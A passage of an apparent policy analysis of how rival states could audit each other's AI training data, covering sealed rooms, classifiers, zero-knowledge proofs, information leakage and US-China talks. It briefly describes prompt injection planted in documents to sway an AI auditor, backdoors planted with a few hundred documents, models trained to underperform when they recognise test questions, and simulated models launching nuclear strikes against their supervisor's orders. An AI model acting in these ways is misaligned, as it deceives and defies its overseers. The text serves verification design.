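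Harack accepts that B may have to keep parts of its test secret for this reason, and because the test may be sensitive, just as B's exclusion list is. B could reasonably publish the code that loads documents, compares answers and controls what leaves, and keep the search terms and the classifier's weights secret. B would have to fix these secret parts in advance with a fingerprint of its own, so that it couldn't adjust the search after learning something about the corpus.

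A would then be running a program it couldn't read on its secret data. Its protection would be that the program could report only a yes or a no, so even a malicious one could do little harm. B would also be taking a risk. All three groups have to run the same classifier to get the same answer, so A's own machines inside the room would hold B's secret, and B would be relying on the same guards and splitters as A.

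B probably couldn't keep its classifier secret after the first audit anyway. Once A knows which 20 million documents the classifier flagged, it can train a copy on them and test its next corpus on that copy before the next audit. B would need a new classifier each time, preferably one that made different mistakes. B could also demand that A resubmit the same corpus when B had a better classifier, a kind of retrospective check that Cankaya favours.

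War games suit the room better in one way. B could send in the real layout of its coast and forces, A could send in its simulator, and a program could check whether the simulated enemy was too similar to B, without either state seeing the other's figures. But a verdict of "too similar" would still confirm A's estimates of B's forces. A could also submit many scenarios with different numbers of destroyers to see which ones the program rejected, so the two sides would have to limit how many A could submit.

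### Doubtful documents

Some documents will need a judgement, particularly if the audit takes place after training. Scher and Thiergart describe a similar scheme for checking how a state uses its models. A classifier supplied by one country runs in the other and can send back only "permitted" or "not permitted", and a multinational committee with no outside connections could examine whatever the classifier rejects. For a corpus, the committee would have to read whatever a stronger model couldn't rule out. Its members would remember what they read, so A would presumably want them to come from countries that had no use for it.

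Technical failures also need an explanation. If a hash doesn't match, A may have cheated, or a cosmic ray may have flipped a bit. Cankaya wants the two sides to agree in advance on a series of steps, each revealing a little more, that would reliably determine whether the cause was error or malice, but he doesn't say what the steps should be.

A good deal depends on them, because his design relies on deterrence. He assumes a cheat that badly wants to avoid exposure, and that such a state will behave if

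*P* × *C* > *G*

where *P* is the probability of detection, *C* is what exposure would cost and *G* is what cheating would gain. If exposure would cost A twice what it stands to gain, B has to catch it more than half the time. But suppose A can pass off half of its detected violations as malfunctions. The expected cost of detection is then no greater than the gain, and even perfect detection wouldn't clearly deter it. A government planning to cheat would therefore welcome a classifier that raises a steady stream of false alarms, since its own violations would look like more of the same.

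### AI systems as auditors

A language model could replace much of the committee. *Agentic Witnessing* (2026) describes a system with three AI agents. One belongs to the party asking the questions. Another belongs to the owner of the data and fetches documents for them. The third, the auditor, runs on protected hardware between the two, and its memory disappears at the end of each session. Everyone can read the auditor's source code. According to Cankaya, the auditor can give only four answers: true, false, unsure and error.

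This would suit an audit in which the excluded content is hard to define, because a model can follow written guidance on what counts as physics and apply it to a textbook on ceramics. The model can also be made to forget what it has read. But A would choose the documents and could plant instructions in them, such as a line stating that the joint panel had already approved the file. *Agentic Witnessing* lists this kind of attack, called prompt injection, as a danger. Harack wouldn't trust this kind of protected hardware against a great power, so the auditor would be better placed in Cankaya's room.

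An AI auditor would face another difficulty in the room, because the three groups of computers have to give identical answers. If each state brought its own model, the models would constantly disagree about borderline documents, and the room would release nothing. Running the same model on all three groups would make them agree, but they would also share its blind spots and any backdoor. Anthropic found that 250 documents can plant a backdoor, so whoever trained the auditor could probably teach it with little effort to approve any page containing a certain phrase. The parties might run several models on all three groups and take a vote, which would make a single backdoor less useful.

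None of the working examples yet reads a corpus for a hostile government. Cankaya mentions an inspector based on Claude, built by Hausenloy and Li, that could tell training from ordinary use from records of chips' power, temperature and memory. Anthropic uses another system, Clio, to study how customers use its models while showing its staff only high-level summaries. It has chosen not to let Clio's findings trigger enforcement automatically. Brundage and colleagues suggest using AI to summarise material that a company won't show its auditors directly, but the auditors would then have to trust the summary.

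### Zero-knowledge proofs

Cankaya's alternative plan does without the room. A would run the search on its own computers and send B a zero-knowledge proof that it had done so honestly. In general terms, A proves the statement

"I know a *w* such that C(*x*, *w*) = *y*"

where C is a program known to both sides, *x* is a public input, *y* is the public result and *w* is secret. For a search, C would be the agreed classifier together with a hash function, *x* the fingerprint of the corpus, and *w* the documents. The result *y* would be "no document scored above the threshold". B would learn that this was true and nothing else about the documents. To prove its training, A would make C the training program and *y* the fingerprint of the finished weights.

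Many such proofs work by turning the computation into an equation between two polynomials, which holds everywhere only if A did each step correctly. A commits to the polynomials and then has to show that they agree at a point it couldn't predict. Two different polynomials of degree *d* can agree at no more than *d* points, so if there are *p* points to choose from, a false claim survives with a probability of at most

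*d* / *p*

With a degree of a billion and 2¹²⁸ points, this is less than one in 10²⁹.

A proof takes little computation to check but a lot to produce. The largest language model for which Cankaya gives a proving time has 13 billion parameters. A proof system called zkLLM took 803 seconds on one A100, an older Nvidia chip, to prove that this model had processed 2,048 tokens correctly. An earlier system, ZKML, needed about an hour, 128 processor cores and a terabyte of memory for a model with 81 million parameters.

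These proving times are short enough for a random sample. B would need a sample of 60,000 documents to rule out a million physics papers. If each document fits into 2,048 tokens, A could prove a 13-billion-parameter classifier's results on that sample in about 13 hours with 1,000 such chips. For the whole corpus, with 20 billion documents of about 1,000 tokens each, 100,000 chips would need two and a half years. Proving time grows roughly with the square root of the model's size, so a classifier a hundredth as large might need three months.

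Proving how a model was trained is harder still. Both of these systems prove what a finished model did, and a training step takes about three times as many operations as running the model on the same text. If proving time rose in proportion, 100,000 chips would need over seven years to prove that a 13-billion-parameter model had trained on 20 trillion tokens, and the leading models are much larger. Rounding is also a problem, because these proofs use whole numbers while AI chips round fractions at every step. Cankaya calls reproducing that rounding inside a proof an open problem. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that Shavit, who worked with Choi on proofs of training data, judged zero-knowledge proofs too inefficient for training runs of this size and suggested a neutral cluster of computers instead. A search avoids the rounding problem, because the two states can choose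 a classifier that uses only whole numbers.

Even a free and instant proof would show only how the agreed classifier scored the documents. If A's corpus contains 1,000 warhead papers disguised as puzzles, and the classifier scores them all as recreation, A can truthfully prove that no document scored above the threshold. B would still need just as much extra sampling to allow for such misses.

A proof may make evasion easier. To produce it, A has to run the classifier, so B can't keep the classifier secret, and A can test disguised data against it as often as it likes. The sealed room protects B's test better than a proof does, though it protects A's data less well. If B cares more about deliberate cheating than about careless filtering, it has good reason to prefer the room.

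The two states may also want people to settle hard cases, but a proof can't include human judgment. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) considers checks that consult an "oracle", an outside source of answers. Ideally, B could confirm the result with much less work and far fewer questions to the oracle than the original check needed. Earlier research found limits on this, even when the data isn't secret. If a joint panel decides what counts as physics, B may have to show it many documents.

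### Counting what leaks

A room that gives one-word answers still leaks if B can ask enough questions. With *k* questions and *m* possible answers to each, B can learn up to

*k* log₂ *m*

bits of information. Thirty-five yes-or-no questions are enough to single out one document among 20 billion. With four possible answers, as in *Agentic Witnessing*, 128 questions could carry 256 bits, the length of a common type of encryption key. A report of exactly how many documents the program flagged could carry 34 bits by itself. B might write a classifier that slightly changed this number depending on whether A's corpus contained a certain intercepted message.

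Refusing to answer can also leak information. The room releases nothing when its computers disagree, so B could have its machines produce a wrong result to send it one bit. Cankaya would limit such faults and investigate if either side exceeded the limit. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) finds a similar problem when AI systems argue before a judge. Even accurate transcripts can gradually reveal what a participant is meant to keep hidden, so the paper recommends adding up everything disclosed over time, including through abandoned sessions. It suggests shorter exchanges and less precise reports as possible remedies. For instance, B could receive "fewer than 1,000" instead of an exact count, though it would then know less about whether A had kept its promise.

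Daley thinks any agreement should have to meet a standard he calls filterability. The equipment should separate the answer about compliance from everything else it could reveal, and the inspected state should be able to check what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. He wants a technical body to measure what each method leaks when inspectors ask repeatedly and combine the answers with other information. The room meets part of this standard, because A gets a copy of everything that leaves. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) argues that users of commercial services should similarly be able to inspect each disclosure that protected hardware makes about their data.

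Daley points to recent work on minimal disclosure that measured and reduced leakage in six bounded verification tasks. He says the results don't establish filterability for a whole agreement with a state as the adversary. A laboratory can count the bits in an answer but can't easily judge how useful they would be to an intelligence service with other sources. Joint testing may also take a long time. Scientists spent two decades developing the monitoring system for the nuclear test ban, and Daley doubts there will be that much time for AI.

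### What redaction can hide

AI companies have recently let outsiders examine secret material on condition that they publish only part of what they learn. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the internal version of Anthropic's August 2026 report on the risk of catastrophic harm from its own models. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. But examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

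Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. It later redacted material in a much deeper assessment, for which METR spent about 11 weeks analysing internal data. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that these redactions kept METR from giving more detailed estimates of how much the company's progress had sped up. But METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) states that the reviewers were free to disclose that there were redactions and whether any finding depended heavily on them.

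Reviewers don't always have the right to disclose that a company has redacted their findings. In a trial at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, each sent one researcher. They had escorts on site and used OpenAI's devices, which never left the building. The company received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the reviewers couldn't independently disclose that it had done so, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

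B's government would be in the same position as the public. If A could edit what the inspectors sent home, B should at least insist that they be free to report that A had cut something and whether the missing material mattered to their conclusion. A would give away only a bit or two of information. The sealed room is safer for B in this respect, because A can't choose which findings to suppress. But METR's reviewers changed their minds after reading examples in full, and if B could only use a program that checks whether a corpus contains physics, it would never learn about anything it hadn't thought to ask.

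## Would rival states agree to it, and what else could give the same assurance?

Even the best sealed room is useless unless both governments agree to use it, and each has reasons to hesitate. A, which has the more advanced programme, would risk exposing its secrets, while B would have to rely for its safety on what A let it see.

### What the leading state gains and risks

A would accept inspection mainly to make B less likely to attack, and B might attack because of a mistake. In an example from AI Frontiers, American officials see China stockpiling advanced chips, conclude that it is surging ahead and prepare to sabotage it, but Beijing is only planning a national cloud service. An audit could clear up a similar mistake about training. For example, if B heard that A's navy had paid for a detailed simulation of B's coast, inspectors might find that the navy used it to forecast storms.

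Against this stands Mueller's warning, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, that openness also helps an attacker. An invented example shows how the two effects compete. Suppose there is a 20% chance that B attacks A's AI programme, and a 30% chance that an attack succeeds. A's risk of losing the programme is then

0.20 × 0.30 = 6%

If the inspectors learn enough about A's buildings and software to raise an attack's chance of success to 50%, A is safer only if the audit lowers the chance of an attack to below 12%. B would also know its odds had improved, which might make an attack more tempting.

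A also has to worry about theft. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, advises the US government to prepare to reverse engineer or steal artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people at most tasks) if China builds it first. Any leading state should assume that its rival is getting similar advice.

Daley argues that if a large enough lead in AI brings a lasting and decisive advantage, the state that expects to win has no incentive to accept monitoring. He thinks limited monitoring is most plausible when neither side can be sure that a temporary lead will last. But B needs reassurance most when A's lead looks permanent, which is when A has the least reason to accept an audit. A would still give up less under an exclusion than under a general limit on AI, since it could stay ahead in everything else.

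American officials' statements suggest that they want to stay ahead in AI. In June 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called China getting ahead the biggest risk that America faces on AI, according to Seth's *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says* (2026). In September President Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He may be more open to talks, which reveal much less than inspections. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution argues in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* that Trump's belief in an American lead gives him more leeway to approve discussions with China.

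### What the trailing state gains and risks

B would gain some protection from a threat it can't match, and perhaps time to catch up. It would also learn how a more advanced programme works. Daley expects a state that is likely to fall behind to welcome monitoring for the warning it gives.

B has less reason to be enthusiastic if A demands inspections in return. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials already value AI talks partly for what they reveal about Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. Inspectors in B's data centres would learn far more. They might discover that B was further behind than A had thought, which would give A less reason to make concessions. They might also find millions of answers copied from A's commercial models, and A's companies would want to know how B got them.

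A clean result could hurt B too. Suppose the inspectors find no physics in the model's training data, and B's parliament then cuts spending on mobile missile launchers because the danger seems to have passed. If A later teaches the model physics in an afternoon, B is worse off than if there had been no audit. B should therefore treat a clean result as a reason to be somewhat less afraid, and keep its other defences.

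B might also fear that signing would make A's lead look legitimate, because B would be agreeing that A may build systems far more capable than B's as long as certain documents are left out of the training data.

### How much proof is enough

Even if both sides want a deal, they still have to decide how small a hidden library B must be able to find, and how reliably. They can use statistics to work out what each level of assurance would require, but not to choose the level.

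Governments faced a similar choice in 1963, when they disputed whether to allow three or seven nuclear test inspections a year. Seismometers couldn't always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have had to visit some of the places where suspicious tremors began. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government should accept and, as Daley emphasises, neither came from a technical expert.

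Some invented figures show why no calculation could have settled it. Suppose there are 70 suspicious tremors a year and inspectors choose among them at random. If one is a secret test, three visits have about a 4% chance of finding it and seven have a 10% chance. If ten are secret tests, the chances of finding at least one rise to about 37% and 68%. Seven visits are better than three, but whether three are enough depends on how much harm a few secret tests would do and how much a cheat would fear a 37% chance of exposure.

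According to Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, technical evidence narrows the range of reasonable answers about whether verification is adequate, and politicians then decide how much of the remaining risk they can tolerate. In the United States, 34 senators can block a treaty, so the standard for adequacy may have to satisfy people who dislike the whole agreement.

For a data audit, B could settle for a sample of 60,000 documents or insist on the 60 million needed to find a library of a thousand papers. The choice should depend on how much a model would learn from a thousand papers, which nobody has measured for physics. It should also depend on B's intelligence and weapons, because a government with good spies and mobile missiles can accept a weaker audit than one with neither.

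The two sides would also have to agree on timing and consequences. Daley notes that if a rival discovers a forbidden training run only after someone has copied the model, the discovery comes too late to serve as a warning. He wants inspectors to be able to challenge suspicious activity quickly. He also wants penalties that increase in steps, such as closer inspection or loss of access to each other's markets. Without such intermediate penalties, B might have to choose between ignoring a stray folder of physics papers and abandoning the treaty.

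### Where Washington and Beijing stand

By late 2026 the United States and China were talking regularly about AI, but they were far from inspecting each other's training data. They had agreed in 2024 that humans must keep control of decisions to fire nuclear weapons. In May 2026 Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Bessent said at the time that one aim was to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, which is easier for the two countries to agree on than limiting each other.

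China's commerce ministry announced on September 24 that China and the United States had held their first AI dialogue as part of their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). A day later, the White House said that the two countries had also agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Both governments' announcements, reproduced in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), describe the dialogue as an exchange of views on risks and benefits. As of November 17, public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

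The official statement closest to verification seems to be Bessent's remark on November 10 that he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release. That would mean sharing methods, but neither side would have to let the other test its models or search its data.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In his account, AI should not act autonomously in major military actions (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) gives a more general Chinese account, in which Xi said that AI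 should always remain under human control. Such a promise covers who gives the orders, and it would not stop either side from training a model on war games against the other.

The United States and China still disagreed over chips. On November 16 the US Commerce Department announced new restrictions to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. The rule took effect on the day of the Shenzhen meeting. It requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil but exempts companies based in the United States, and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. A leading state that thinks it can hold its rival back by withholding chips has less need to reassure it. But the leading state could also offer chips, perhaps in exchange for inspections of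 its rival.

The US government would also have to know what its own companies had done before it could show anything to Beijing. In August 2026 the Institute for Progress (IFP), another Washington think tank, was still urging Congress to pass a law on transparency about automated AI research. It also wanted at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government body that works with companies on testing their models. The US government is still building the capacity to examine American models, so it is poorly placed to vouch for their training data.

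Trump and Xi expected to meet again in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Chan considered any AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

### Other ways to reassure a rival

B wants to know whether A can harm it, and checking A's training data is only one way to find out. B could also test A's model, limit A's computing power, ask A to write rules for the model, or limit the weapons that the model might help build.

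| Measure | What it would show | What it would expose | How ready it is | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data audit | Excluded content is missing from a declared model's corpus | Much of the corpus and the training programs | Search tools exist; proof that the corpus trained the model is not ready for rival states | A can add the content later |
| Testing the finished model | What the model does when B tests it | The model's answers and B's questions | Companies do it now | A model may hide an ability or need more attempts |
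| Limit on training computing power | A has not trained a very large new model | Where A's chips are and how A uses them | Inspectors could count chips soon; reliable monitoring would take years | Better algorithms get more out of the same computing power |
| Rules in a model's specification | How A says the model should behave | Almost nothing | Companies already publish such rules | A can change the rules or train the model to ignore them |
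| Visible limits on weapons and forces | A has not built or deployed certain weapons | Numbers and positions of weapons | Many methods are decades old | Cyberattacks and war plans are not visible |

#### Testing the model

A test checks for the ability itself, wherever it came from. If A's model had worked out a weapon's physics from mathematics textbooks, a data audit would miss this, but a test might catch it. B's scientists could also put physics papers in the prompt to see what the model could do with material that A might supply later.

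A model can fail every problem in a test and still be useful for weapons work. Suppose B sets 300 weapons problems and the model solves none. If the problems are representative, B can be 95% confident that the model would solve fewer than 1% of similar problems. But a model that succeeds on average once in 1,000 attempts has a 74% chance of failing all 300. A could run that model 10,000 times on a problem that mattered, expect about ten correct answers and have its engineers pick them out.

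The model may also hide what it can do. Help Net Security compares this to malware that detects a test environment and stays inactive until it reaches a real target. A could train its model to fail when it recognises one of B's questions. An audit has an advantage here, because the model's behaviour doesn't affect whether a document is missing from the training data. Tests and audits are therefore more useful together than either is alone.

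#### Limiting computing power

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about four times the higher limit. The treaty would also ban groups of more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside monitored sites.

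This would reassure B about far more than physics, since A couldn't train the next generation of models at all, but it would be harder for A to accept. Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty would mean giving up America's lead and some beneficial uses of AI, and that inspections might leak sensitive information. They also say the political will for it does not yet exist.

The limit would not control what a smaller model learns. Adding three billion tokens of physics to an existing model with 50 billion parameters takes roughly

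6 × (5 × 10¹⁰) × (3 × 10⁹) = 9 × 10²⁰ operations

which is less than a tenth of the level at which monitoring begins. Sixteen H100 chips could do it in under two days.

Any fixed limit also becomes weaker over time. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three to 60 each year. After two years, a training run at the limit could match one that would take nine to 3,600 times as much computing power today. The treaty would therefore restrict some research too. Barnett adds that states may refuse to let inspectors into military data centres or secret research programmes. A refusal would be a problem even if the state had no secret AI programme, because its rival would still need to check.

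#### Writing rules for the model

A specification sets out how a developer wants its model to behave. A could publish one that forbids the model from planning attacks on B or designing weapons that would defeat B's nuclear deterrent. IFP wants Congress to legislate for more transparency about specifications, though it is concerned with the safety of American AI and not with reassuring China.

B would learn very little from published rules, because A could easily publish one version and keep another for the army. Models also break rules that their developers sincerely want them to follow. Help Net Security describes a study of simulated crises in which some of the twelve models launched nuclear strikes in defiance of their supervisor's commands. The published rules are more useful as a standard for tests, because B can check the model's behaviour against them.

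#### Limiting the weapons

B is ultimately worried about missiles, submarines and armies, which are easier to count than documents. If B fears that A's AI will design a perfect missile defence, the two states could limit the number of interceptors, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in 1972. That limit would not require them to agree on which training documents count as physics.

This works because a design still has to be made into a weapon. Fearon argues that there will almost always be delays between an AI's idea and its use in war, because engineers have to build the weapon, factories have to produce it and soldiers have to practise with it. B could watch for tests and new factories during that time.

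Inspectors have handled difficult cases before. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, they had to distinguish the banned Soviet SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, which had an identical first stage. According to Help Net Security, they did so by measuring neutrons. But even well-tested inspection arrangements need political support. New START, which limited American and Russian strategic warheads, expired in February 2026, and China was never a party to it.

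Limits on weapons don't stop A from preparing a cyberattack, which it could do without building anything a satellite would see. They also don't show whether A has rehearsed a war with its existing forces. A war-game exclusion is meant to cover this gap, but B can also reduce the danger by itself, without A's consent or any inspections. Fearon suggests that states can protect conventional missiles as they protect nuclear ones, by moving them around and making them hard to target. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, similarly recommend building resilience instead of restricting progress towards advanced AI.

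### What they could try first

The two countries could begin by testing their search tools on public data. A small team of engineers from each would agree on a written definition of physics and choose a large corpus that anyone can download. The Chinese team would hide 1,000 physics papers in one copy, some unchanged, some translated and some rewritten as puzzles. The American team would look for them, and then the teams would swap roles. If the searchers found 800, both governments would know that the tools find about 80% of such papers, with a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points. They would also know how many harmless documents people had to read during the search.

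The same teams could practise the later stages on Gensyn's published model, whose data and training steps are open. One team would add a specialist library to a copy of the run, and the other would try to find the altered steps by replaying a sample. Neither team would share any secret data.

Nobody seems to have proposed this exact exercise, but most of its parts have advocates. Daley suggests that tests of verification tools could begin as parallel national or unofficial exercises. He cites as a precedent the Group of Scientific Experts, which worked on methods for verifying the nuclear test ban before governments had agreed on the treaty. He also wants the testers to disclose their funding and let others repeat their work. IFP recommends that the United States use its dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. Within the United States, it proposes shared hardware for testing,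 prize competitions and a fully verifiable data centre.

Both teams would have a reason to hold back. If the Chinese team had found a way to rewrite a physics paper so that no classifier recognised it, Beijing might prefer to keep the method secret, and Washington would do the same. The exercise would then make the tools look better than they are. For sensitive tests, Daley proposes a panel that both sides trust, which would keep the evasion methods private and publish only the conclusions and their margins of error. Such a panel may be hard to assemble.

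Meetings between weapons scientists have had some success before. American and Chinese nuclear laboratories ran an exchange from 1994 to 1999 on how to protect nuclear material and verify disarmament. It ended after a congressional committee accused China of stealing American weapons secrets. An exercise on public text would give critics less to object to.

A more ambitious pilot would examine one narrow military system. Help Net Security proposes that states first agree on what to share for inspection, including training data, code, weights and logs, with protections so that nobody has to hand over everything. It suggests starting with a scheme that tracks only the computing power used for military AI. Vaynman and Volpe, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military systems easy to distinguish from civilian ones, for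 example by running them on different hardware. If that worked, inspectors could examine a military system without examining a company's general-purpose model.

A program that steers a patrol drone might be a good candidate, particularly if A was about to retire it. It would have learned mostly in a simulator, so the inspectors would have a limited amount of code to read. They could run the scenario generator and replay a few hundred randomly chosen training missions to check that no more than about 1% took place over B's coast. A would reveal something about how the old drone flew, and B would find out whether A's engineers could reproduce their own training runs when asked. B would learn nothing about A's most powerful model, which is the one it fears.
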